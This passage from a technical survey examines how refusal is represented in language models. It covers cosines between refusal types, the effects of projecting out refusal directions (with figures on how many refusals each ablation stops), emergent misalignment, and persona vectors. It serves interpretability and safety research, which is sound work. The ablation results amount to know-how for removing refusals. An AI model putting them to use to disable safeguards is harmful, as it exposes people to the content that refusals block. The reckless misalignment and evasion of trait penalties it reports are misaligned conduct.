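A stream of d numbers can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more than d features by using directions that are only close to right angles, so these directions overlap somewhat. The small network that stored 16 features in four numbers is an extreme case.

The Welch bound is a lower bound on how much directions must overlap when there are more of them than dimensions. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m larger than d, the Gram matrix is the m × m table of all their inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to m. Its eigenvalues (the factors by which the matrix scales vectors without turning them) also sum to m, and at most d of them are non-zero because the vectors span at most d dimensions.

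The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when all d are equal to m/d, which gives m²/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. After we take away the m ones on the diagonal, the squared cosines of the m(m − 1) remaining entries must add up to at least m²/d − m. Their average is therefore at least

(m − d)/(d(m − 1))

For 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the largest squared cosine between two directions must be at least 12,800/(3,584 × 16,383) = 0.000218. At least one pair therefore has an absolute cosine of about 0.015 or more. Projecting out one direction of a pair with a cosine of 0.015 removes about 0.02% of the other's squared length. Adding more directions hardly changes this, since the bound on the cosine never rises above 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. To force a typical cosine of 0.5, the directions would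 have to lie in about four dimensions.

The bound is a minimum, but randomly chosen directions do nearly as well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that any pair of random directions exceeds a given cosine. For 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions, the formula gives a more than 99% chance that no pair exceeds 0.12. Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active together. Fifty active features of strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.015 to the same read-out, would shift it by 0.75 if their contributions all had the same sign.

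Crowding alone explains small overlaps with mixed positive and negative signs, but not a set of refusal directions whose cosines are all around 0.5. A trained model may place particular features much closer together than crowding requires. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that SAE features that tend to occur together also lie closer together than chance would predict. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the placement of features needs a separate explanation, because superposition alone would allow almost any nearly perpendicular arrangement.

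Garg and colleagues also show that features can overlap heavily and still be read separately. They distinguish the vector that a feature adds to the stream from the probe vector used to read it. Say two features add (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.5, and later layers read them with the probes (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Each probe gives 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other. Features can be read separately when each probe is nearly at right angles to the other features' vectors, even if those vectors are not at right angles to one another.

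Projecting out the first feature's direction turns the second feature's vector into (−0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The second probe still reads 1, so the edit hasn't weakened the second feature. But the first probe now reads −0.5 whenever the second feature is active, when it should read 0. Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements require long vectors. If all the feature and probe vectors have a length near 1 and the readings are accurate, different features must be nearly at right angles.

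### A component that two kinds of refusal share

Models refuse some requests because they lack the knowledge to answer and others because answering would be unsafe. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these two types of refusal share a component, using separate benign controls for each.

Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and wording within each set as constant as possible. In one set, every prompt requests a phone number. The request for the number of a character in an invented novel should prompt a knowledge refusal, and its control requests the number of the Library of Congress. The request for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building should prompt a safety refusal, and its control requests the number of the building's management office. Son and colleagues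 started from 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts and kept only sets on which all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its standard chat version and in a version further trained on both kinds of refusal.

For each type, they took the difference of means between the refused prompts and their controls. They then trained linear classifiers, or probes, to separate refused prompts of one type from their controls, and tested the probes on the other type. The cosines below come from the layer where the two directions are most similar.

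| Model | Cosine between the two refusal directions | Safety probe tested on knowledge refusals | Knowledge probe tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama, further trained | 0.745 | 85.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen | 0.789 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen, further trained | 0.750 | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma, further trained | 0.699 | 86.3% | 59.5% |

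Two newer models gave cosines of 0.72 and 0.78, and a separate set of 125 matched examples gave 0.76 in the one model tested on it. The overlap is therefore not limited to one model or one set of prompts.

The overlap could come from shared wording. The better safeguard against this is subtraction, which removes from each direction whatever a refused prompt and its control have in common. Son and colleagues also argue that wording isn't the cause, because at every layer the activations on the two kinds of refused prompt were less alike than those on the two kinds of control. In Llama, for example, the cosine was 0.898 for the refused prompts and 0.938 for the controls. This argument is weak, since controls that share a template should resemble each other closely if wording drives the similarity.

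Separate controls also reduce the shared-baseline problem, but they don't eliminate it. If the two control averages nearly coincide, the directions effectively share a benign average, and a cosine of 0.5 would not be evidence of a common component. The measured cosines are higher. To produce them without a common component, the benign average would have to be about 1.5 to 2 times as far from the centre as the refusal averages.

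Son and colleagues then split each refusal direction into a part along the line midway between the two directions and a part perpendicular to that line. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the type-specific part 0.32–0.39. These lengths give no information beyond the cosine ρ between the two directions, because for two unit vectors they are always √((1 + ρ)/2) and √((1 − ρ)/2). Even if a shared baseline produced a cosine of only 0.5, the common part would have a length of 0.87.

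The probes provide independent evidence. A probe trained to separate all refusals from all controls scored about 0.45 above its level with shuffled labels, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A probe trained to separate knowledge refusals from safety refusals scored only about 0.11 above its shuffled level. It is therefore much easier to read from these activations whether the model will refuse than why it will refuse.

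The table also shows that probes trained on safety refusals work well on knowledge refusals, while probes trained on knowledge refusals do little better than guessing on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the common component. Part of the gap may instead arise because a probe also learns a threshold, and a threshold that suits one type of prompt may be badly placed for the other.

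In the behavioural test, steering the models with each refusal direction on control prompts generally made refusals more frequent, most of all in the further-trained Llama and least in the further-trained Gemma. In Llama, each direction caused refusals on both types of control. Adding only the type-specific parts shifted the reasons given in two example answers, towards missing knowledge in one and safety in the other.

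These results make it likely that the directions share a real component. But the test doesn't isolate that component, because the researchers added the full directions and didn't report how adding or removing the shared component alone affects refusals. The evidence would be much stronger if removing only the shared component weakened both kinds of refusal, while removing a type-specific component weakened just one.

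### Whether the cosine measures the right thing

Cosine similarity uses the ordinary (Euclidean) inner product, which gives every coordinate of the stream equal weight. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's training objective does not single out this inner product. The probability of a word depends on the inner product of the final activation with that word's output vector. The objective includes no inner products between output vectors, so the angles between them can change without affecting the model's predictions.

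For example, let two concepts have the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the activation be (2, 3), which gives readings of 2 and 3. If we change the directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the activation to (2, 1), the readings are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the concepts rises from 0 to 0.71. In general, multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the transposed inverse of A leaves all the probabilities the same.

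Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but a change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. A *causal inner product* is one that puts all separable concepts at right angles. To estimate it, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept has no correlation with its value on a separable one. This leads to

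⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors γ over the vocabulary. The assumption leaves some freedom, and this is the simplest choice. It amounts to *whitening*, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking the ordinary inner product.

In Meta's LLaMA-2, the directions for most separable concepts were already close to right angles under the Euclidean version. The main exception was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts until Park and colleagues switched to the causal version. In Gemma-2B, only the causal cosines reflected meaning. The causal version also gave a large overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German, but almost none between English-to-French and German-to-Spanish. This matches the head-to-head calculation, in which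 differences overlap when they share a member.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) suggest why Euclidean angles work as well as they do. In their simplified model of next-word prediction, training tends to bring the directions for unrelated concepts closer to perpendicular, though they warn that the conditions for this can fail in real models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a sceptical reply to related work on categories and hierarchies, argues that the right angles reported in that work are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. Random directions in such spaces are also nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 is weak evidence that an inner product has captured meaning.

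The choice of inner product matters most when a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. Suppose two behaviour directions are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). Their cosine is 0.99. If the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 across prompts and the other two have a standard deviation of 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0.2), with a cosine of 0.04. The shared 10 could also be sampling error. With 32 prompts in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 12.5 on that coordinate, and directions computed from the same benign prompts share part of this error.

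Recomputing the cosine after whitening, or without the few most variable dimensions, will expose an overlap of this kind. If the cosine drops sharply, the overlap may still be real, because a dimension may vary so much because it separates refused prompts from answered ones, and whitening then shrinks a real common component. The theory also doesn't fully cover refusal. Park and colleagues derived their inner product for the output layer and say that they don't address intermediate activations, where most edits take place. Their method also needs pairs of words that differ in one concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that concepts such as truthfulness have no such pairs. Refusal probably has none either.

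The Euclidean cosine is still the right measure for predicting what an edit does to a vector, because ordinary projection uses the same inner product. Projecting (1, 0, 10) out of the vector (0, 1, 10) removes 98% of the vector's squared length and leaves (−0.99, 1, 0.10). Nearly all of the loss is in the third coordinate, and the second doesn't change, so a layer that reads only the second coordinate is unaffected.

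## What happens to other classes when one class's direction is removed?

In a test of Google's Gemma-2-9B on 227 prompts that it normally refuses, projecting out the direction for refusing to help with crimes stopped 32 of the refusals, compared with one for the hate speech refusal direction. The effects differed this much even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.92, which means that projecting out either one removes 84% of the other's squared length.

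These figures come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues. The paper compares eleven classes of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-7B. It directly tests how removing one class's direction affects the others, but several of its tables need careful reading.

### Eleven classes of refusal

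Seven of the classes concern the content of a request. Four of these come from the test set SorryBench: hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice. General harmful requests come from WildGuardMix, and another class of unsafe requests comes from CoCoNot. The seventh class comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. The paper calls this class "over-refusal" and describes it as harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. But according to its appendix, the refused prompts are XSTest's unsafe ones, so the class belongs with the other harmful requests.

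The remaining four classes, all from CoCoNot, cover requests that are ill-posed because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks (such as drawing), or treat the model as a person.

For each class, the researchers computed a difference of means between 32 prompts that the model rightly refused and 32 harmless prompts that it answered. They used a classifier called WildGuard to identify refusals. Where three human annotators agreed, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a search for stock phrases. The annotators disagreed mostly about replies that asked for clarification or offered partial help. Such replies are likely to be common in the ill-posed classes, so the results for those classes are less certain.

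The directions hardly depend on which 32 prompts are in the sample. Directions from repeated samples of the same class had mean cosines of 0.975 to 0.990, depending on the class. This is slightly too favourable for the smallest classes, because SorryBench supplied only 50 hate speech prompts and any two samples of 32 must share at least 14. Even so, sampling error can't explain the much lower cosines between classes:

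| | General harm | XSTest | CoCoNot safety | Hate speech | Crimes | Inappropriate | Advice | Humanising | Incomplete | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.63 | | | | | | | | | |
| CoCoNot safety | 0.66 | 0.55 | | | | | | | | |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.88 | | | | | | | |
| Crimes | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.92 | | | | | | |
| Inappropriate | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 | | | | | |
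| Advice | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | | | | |
| Humanising | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 | | | |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.46 | | |
| Indeterminate | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 | |
| Unsupported | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

In Gemma, the only model for which the researchers report these values, the classes form two clusters. The average cosine is 0.71 among the seven content classes and 0.65 among the four ill-posed ones, but only 0.42 between a content class and an ill-posed one.

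Part of this pattern may come from the datasets. Ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting the same benign average, which alone can produce cosines of about 0.5. For the SorryBench and CoCoNot classes, the benign prompts also come from a different dataset, WildGuardMix, so those directions mix refusal with whatever else distinguishes the datasets, such as length or phrasing. Only the general-harm and XSTest directions are computed from prompts within a single dataset, and they overlap least with the ill-posed classes, with average cosines of 0.24 and 0.12. The other five content classes average between 0.43 and 0.64, and the highest is CoCoNot's safety class, which comes from the same dataset as the ill-posed classes.

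Joad and colleagues checked whether the classes differ mainly in subject matter. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, and every class covered many of them. They also had a model rewrite 32 safety prompts as requests for something the model can't do, while keeping the topic. Steering with the direction from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Five other rewritings worked less well. Two had no such effect, and three raised the number of safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33.

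It is less clear whether the directions represent refusal, because they may mix it with harmfulness, as Arditi and colleagues' direction does. The researchers also computed a direction from harmless prompts alone, by comparing those the model refused with those it answered. If both directions represented refusal, they should be similar, but their mean cosine similarity was only about 0.10. The researchers conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, not a general axis of refusal.

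### Adding any of the directions causes refusals

Joad's team first added each of the eleven directions to the activations. At the highest strength they used on Gemma, each direction made the model refuse about 90% or more of both the harmful and the harmless test prompts. They describe the directions as acting like a single control knob.

But when a model refuses nearly everything, the directions' effects can't differ much. At 30% of that strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% with three of the ill-posed directions to 82% with the advice direction. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the curves are near-identical only at high strength. The refusal rates without steering are also uncertain. The researchers chose prompts so that each unsteered model would refuse exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, but one of their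 tables shows unsteered Llama refusing 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones.

Two directions can produce the same refusal rate but different reasons for refusing. When the team steered Gemma along the humanising or unsupported direction, all of its refusals cited its limits as an AI, even though the requests were harmful. When they used the general-harm direction, all of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where the humanising direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

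### Removing one safety direction

In the first removal experiment, the researchers projected out one direction, which they call safety-derived. They tested each class on 47 prompts that Gemma normally refuses. Gemma then refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crimes or inappropriate topics. It still refused 4% of the XSTest prompts, 6% of those asking for professional advice, 11% of the general harmful requests and 15% of CoCoNot's unsafe requests.

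Refusals fell less in the ill-posed classes. Gemma still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% in each of the other three classes. The difference between 34% and 45% is five prompts and may be chance, but the gap between the two clusters is too large to be chance. Llama and Qwen were broadly similar and refused between 11% and 49% of the ill-posed requests after the edit. We can't tell how far refusals fell in those two models, because the researchers selected the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour.

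The researchers conclude that refusals of ill-posed requests involve components that the safety direction doesn't capture. Some of these prompts may also leave the model little else to do. If a user asks for a translation of a document but forgets to attach it, a model with no refusal mechanism might still ask for the document, and the classifier might count that as a refusal.

The researchers never identify the direction they removed, but it doesn't appear to be the general-harm direction. In a separate test, projecting out the general-harm direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The cosine table therefore may not explain these results, even though the general-harm direction's cosines match the pattern well, at 0.51 to 0.73 with the other content classes and 0.13 to 0.31 with the ill-posed ones.

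A better candidate is another direction from WildGuardMix prompts. In that separate test, removing it stopped 96% of Gemma's refusals in the content classes. The match is still imperfect, because removing it stopped 25% of refusals in the ill-posed classes, compared with 58% in the first experiment. The paper doesn't give this direction's cosines with the eleven class directions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether cosine predicts which refusals disappear.

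### Removing each class's own direction

The separate test provides a fairer comparison, because we know which direction the researchers removed each time. They projected out each class-specific direction in turn and counted how many refusals stopped across all eleven classes together, using new prompts. The table gives the percentages:

| Direction removed | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
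| Crimes | 14.1 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Unsupported | 3.1 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| General harm | 1.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| XSTest | 1.3 | 91.8 | 39.8 |
| Inappropriate | 1.3 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Indeterminate | 1.3 | 2.6 | 22.3 |
| Hate speech | 0.4 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| CoCoNot safety | 0.4 | 59.5 | 32.0 |
| Humanising | 0.4 | 1.3 | 19.5 |
| Advice | 0.0 | 8.2 | 19.5 |
| Incomplete | 0.0 | 1.3 | 17.6 |

These are the appendix's figures. A summary in the main text gives different ones for XSTest (4.0, 73.5 and 32.9) without explanation.

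The Llama column probably overstates the effects. According to the text, the researchers tested Llama on 203 prompts that it refuses, but the table lists 256 prompts, chosen because a Qwen model refuses them. If Llama already answers the other 53, an edit that did nothing would score about 21%, which is higher than seven of the column's eleven figures.

In Gemma, most of the edits miss their targets. Removing the advice direction didn't stop any refusals on test prompts from any class, including advice. Yet adding the same direction made Gemma refuse every test prompt. The advice direction is therefore sufficient but not necessary for refusal in this model.

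Adding a direction can make a model refuse even when removing it doesn't stop refusals. Suppose later layers produce a refusal whenever some read-out exceeds 10, and each unit of a direction v adds 0.3 to that read-out. A harmful prompt has a read-out of 20 and contains 10 units of v. Projecting out v lowers the read-out by 3, to 17, so the model still refuses. A harmless prompt has a read-out of 2, and adding 100 units of v raises it to 32, so the model refuses that prompt too. Steering can make up for v's small effect per unit by adding more units, but projection can remove only the units already present.

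The misses may also be partly due to using one layer and one token position per model for all eleven classes, as these may not suit every class. Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction partly for how well removing it suppressed refusal. Plain projection may also contribute, because it sets the component to zero instead of its usual level on answered prompts. If that level is far below zero, the edited activation may remain on the refusing side. The edit does work on Gemma, since removing the other WildGuardMix direction stopped 76% of refusals on the same prompts.

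In Qwen, removing one class's direction sometimes stopped refusals in other classes too. Removing the XSTest direction stopped 97% of refusals in the content classes and 81% in the ill-posed ones. The figures were 72% and 34% for CoCoNot's safety direction, and 57% and 30% for the crime direction. These three directions also had the largest effects in a smaller Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, where removing each one stopped between 67% and 77% of all refusals.

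Removing a direction can leave most of the targeted refusals in place and still stop refusals in other classes. Removing the general-harm direction from Qwen stopped 12 of 158 refusals in the content classes, which include general harm, and 17 of 74 in the ill-posed classes. The edit was about three times as likely to stop a refusal in the ill-posed classes as in the content classes. These counts are small, and the removal tables include no random direction for comparison. Some of the ill-posed cases may have changed only because the edit changed the wording of a borderline reply.

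The cosine between class directions doesn't predict well whether removing one will miss its target or remove other behaviours. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crimes have similar average cosines with the other content classes (0.78 and 0.81), but removing the hate speech direction stopped 1 refusal and removing the crime direction stopped 32. The XSTest direction has the lowest average cosine with the other ten classes, 0.38, yet removing it had by far the widest effect in Qwen. This comparison is only suggestive because the cosines come from a different model. The researchers report the results for whole clusters, so we can't tell whether removing the crime direction affects hate speech more than professional advice, for example.

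Removing a direction learned from a mixture of classes stops refusals more broadly than removing most class-specific directions. How much more broadly is unclear, because the main text and the appendix disagree. According to the summary, removing a direction that mixes all eleven classes stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. In the appendix, those exact figures are listed for other directions, and the directions that do mix all eleven classes average 46%, 35% and 38%. The results still suggest that the classes share a component, but the evidence is weaker than the summary implies.

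### Do the classes share SAE features?

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain how directions that differ so much can all cause refusal. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features. For each class, the researchers rank the features by how much more often they fire on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A feature that fires on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered prompts would score 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75.

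Steering with the average direction of the ten highest-ranked features made the models refuse more often, and random features had much weaker effects. Together, the top features also closely reproduced each class's direction, with mean cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. This suggests that the top-ranked features are relevant. But each class had its own ranking, so the result doesn't show that the classes share the same features.

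The main evidence for sharing comes from much longer lists of the top 1,000 features for each class. The researchers report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, are on all eleven lists, and call these a reusable core of refusal features. But those numbers are inconsistent with another part of the appendix. At the same three layers, the lists for XSTest and CoCoNot safety share only 787, 767 and 731 features. A feature on all eleven lists must be on both of these, so the core can't be larger than their overlap.

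An overlap of 731 is still far more than the 61 we would expect between two random lists of 1,000, but inactive features could account for much of it. Only a few of an SAE's features fire at a time, and the researchers examined a single token position. If only a few hundred features ever fire there, the rest of each list must be inactive features, which all score zero. Software often breaks ties in a fixed order, such as by feature number, which would put the same inactive features on every list.

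The researchers say their method keeps only features with positive scores, which would prevent this. However, every list has exactly 1,000 entries, and they don't report how many of those features fire. The overlaps also have little relation to the cosines. At the middle layer, the XSTest and humanising lists share 936 features and their directions have a cosine of 0.24, while the crime and CoCoNot safety lists share only 789 features and their directions have a cosine of 0.89. Repeating the comparison with only the features that fire would settle the question.

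The labels for the shared features may also be unreliable. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly. It labelled feature 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" when the prompts came from all the datasets, and "Unsupported modality request" when they came from CoCoNot. The feature may respond to both kinds of prompt, but the labels may also describe the available examples better than the feature itself.

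### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

A later study, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), examined three reasons for not answering: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would be harmful. It avoids mismatched datasets by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should prevent an answer. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" makes it clear. The researchers computed each direction from 64 such pairs, mostly in Qwen3-4B, a model that can reason before it answers.

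With each direction taken from the layer where it had its largest effect, the cosine was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions had cosines within about 0.02 of zero. The three layers differ, so these are not quite cosines within a single activation space. Even so, the overlap between missing knowledge and harm looks small compared with the dominant common component that Son and colleagues found in the directions for knowledge and safety refusals.

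Despite the low cosines, the edits affected more than their targets. Subtracting the harm direction made the model less likely to abstain when it lacked knowledge. For example, when asked who played a nonexistent character in a real film, the model originally expressed uncertainty, but after the edit it named an actress. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction similarly led the model to invent a name when asked an ambiguous question about a newspaper's editor.

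These edits subtract a fixed 16 units along a direction rather than projecting it out, which makes small overlaps between directions matter more. When two directions have a cosine of 0.19, subtracting 16 units of one lowers the component along the other by about 3 units. Projecting out the first would remove only 3.6% of the other direction's squared length. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how large the side effects of projection would be.

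The side effects were also asymmetric. Edits along the missing-knowledge and harm directions each changed abstention for both of the other reasons. Edits along the ambiguity direction changed abstention for missing knowledge but left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged. Itai and colleagues note that the low cosine similarity between the ambiguity and harm directions is consistent with this small effect on refusals. But the same low cosine applies to edits along the harm direction, which did change abstention on ambiguous questions.

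They also repeated the experiment with directions from independently collected datasets, such as harmful instructions from one source and harmless ones from another. These directions had consistently smaller effects than those from matched pairs. This may help explain why so many of Joad and colleagues' class directions miss their targets, since nine of the eleven compare prompts from different datasets. The comparison somewhat favours matched pairs, because the test questions came from the same templates as the matched pairs.

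### Misalignment and character traits

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarises a 2025 experiment by Soligo and colleagues on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on harmful examples. They computed a difference of means between a misaligned model and the model it came from. Projecting this direction out at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and doing so at a single layer reduced them to 4%. Projecting the same direction out of two models with different training data removed 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers.

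This transfer is far better than most of the class-specific refusal directions achieved. However, all the misaligned models came from the same original model, and their directions had cosines above 0.8 with one another at nearly every layer. Each test also measured the same behaviour. The result shows that different harmful training data can produce misalignment along a similar direction, but it does not show whether removing that direction affects anything else.

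In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) provide some further evidence of a common mechanism. They trained three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in every copy. Replacing the outputs of each copy's five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. That test used only nine prompts, and it replaced whole head outputs instead of removing a direction.

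*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model that represent a reckless speaker, and tests the effect of projecting them out throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing the reckless-speaker directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, lowering its score from 0.902 to 0.

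The score for the second loss uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes a model's answers more responsible will lower the score. The loss therefore isn't independent evidence of a side effect. Giving reckless advice in one field may also be part of being reckless in general. In a similar experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), which the paper also summarises, removing a persona direction during training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill it had learned.

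A second intervention gives clearer evidence that reducing misalignment can weaken other behaviours. It prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that the misaligned models had in common. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for portraying a capable villain when asked also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50. With the same restriction on random directions, the score was 9.56.

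For character traits, the evidence is less direct. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy (excessive agreeableness and flattery). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers compute it as a difference of means between responses to system prompts that encourage the trait and responses to prompts that suppress it. Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised in the persona-subspace paper, report that negative traits tend to change together. Removing one trait's direction might therefore weaken others, but the traits could also change together because the same training data encourages all of them. To find out, researchers would need to remove one trait's direction and score the other traits.

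Chen and colleagues also found that intervening on a trait's direction can miss the trait. When they penalised changes along that direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

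## Why can removing one direction affect another at right angles to it?

Projecting out a direction v does not change an activation's component along a perpendicular direction u, because the change is proportional to u·v, which is zero. This holds only at the point of the edit. The next layer computes its output from the edited activation, and how much it adds along u may depend on the component along v that was removed.

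Suppose the two-number stream carries warnings along u = (1, 0) and refusal along v = (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, and the activation on some prompt is (3, 5). The next layer contains a neuron, a unit that outputs nothing until its input passes a threshold. This neuron computes max(0, b − 2), where b is the component along v, and the layer adds the result along u. In the unedited model, the neuron outputs 3 and the stream becomes (6, 5). Removing the v component changes the activation to (3, 0), so the neuron outputs nothing and the warning reading after this layer is 3 instead of 6.

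The warning reading can also rise. If the neuron instead computes max(0, 4 − b), it writes 0 in the unedited model and 4 after the edit, so the reading goes from 3 to 7.

A layer without thresholds could have a similar effect by copying a fixed multiple of b onto u, but thresholds make the effect depend on the prompt. When b is 1, the first neuron writes nothing with or without the edit, so a test on such prompts would show no side effect.

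Researchers usually project a direction out at every layer, so that later layers can't write it back. This keeps the component along v at zero, but the component along u can still change, because every layer receives a changed input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) edited all 80 layers of a model, and every answer differed from its unedited version, even though some still showed the target behaviour. One changed word can alter the rest of a text, so these differences don't measure damage.

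Editing every layer can also affect a second behaviour because the edit removes the same v throughout, while that behaviour's direction may change from layer to layer. If the warning direction is (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.8, 0.6) at layer 20, removing (0, 1) leaves it unchanged at layer 10 but removes 36% of its squared length at layer 20. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of steering several behaviours at once, found that the same pair of behaviour directions could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. A cosine of 0 at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee a cosine of 0 at the others.

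Right angles between features still help limit side effects. A theorem in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) bounds the difference between what a change to one feature should do to a model's output and what it actually does. The bound has two parts, a baseline error and a term from the intervention that is small when the features are nearly perpendicular. But the theorem covers only a single representation and the output computed from it, not how features affect one another through a stack of layers.

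### Two perpendicular refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether perpendicular directions are independent in practice. The work on the causal inner product had already given them reason to doubt it. They took the usual difference-of-means direction for refusal and searched for a second direction, at right angles to it, that also controlled refusal. Then, on 128 harmful instructions, they projected out one direction and tracked how strongly the activations expressed the other through the layers, measured by the cosine between the activations and that direction.

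Removing either direction lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the other in later layers. In the example's terms, later layers wrote less of u when v was missing, and vice versa.

The researchers therefore propose a stricter criterion than a right angle. Two directions λ and μ are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ removed, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ removed, μ)

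Here "removed" means projected out at every layer up to and including the one being examined, so the criterion includes all the indirect effects that accumulate across those layers.

Perpendicular directions don't quite satisfy this definition, even at the first edit. The activation 2u + v has a cosine of 2/√5 = 0.894 with u. Removing v leaves 2u, which has a cosine of 1, because the component along u is still 2 but the whole vector is shorter. This effect raises the cosine, so it can't have caused the falls that Wollschläger and colleagues observed. But those falls could partly reflect growth in the rest of the activation rather than a loss along the tracked direction.

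The researchers searched for directions that came close to meeting the criterion over the first 90% of the layers, and found several that controlled refusal. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the first of these and the difference-of-means direction barely affected each other. Each further direction also had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and the later ones tended to control refusal less well.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses a different test of independence on two directions involved in moral judgements. If the directions don't interact, intervening on them in either order should give the same result. The difference between the two orders averaged 0.719, compared with 0.915 for 100 random pairs of directions. The study interprets this as evidence of independent pathways. But the pair fell at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, meaning about eight of them were even less sensitive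 to order, so the result is weak evidence that this pair is unusual.

### Cones of refusal directions

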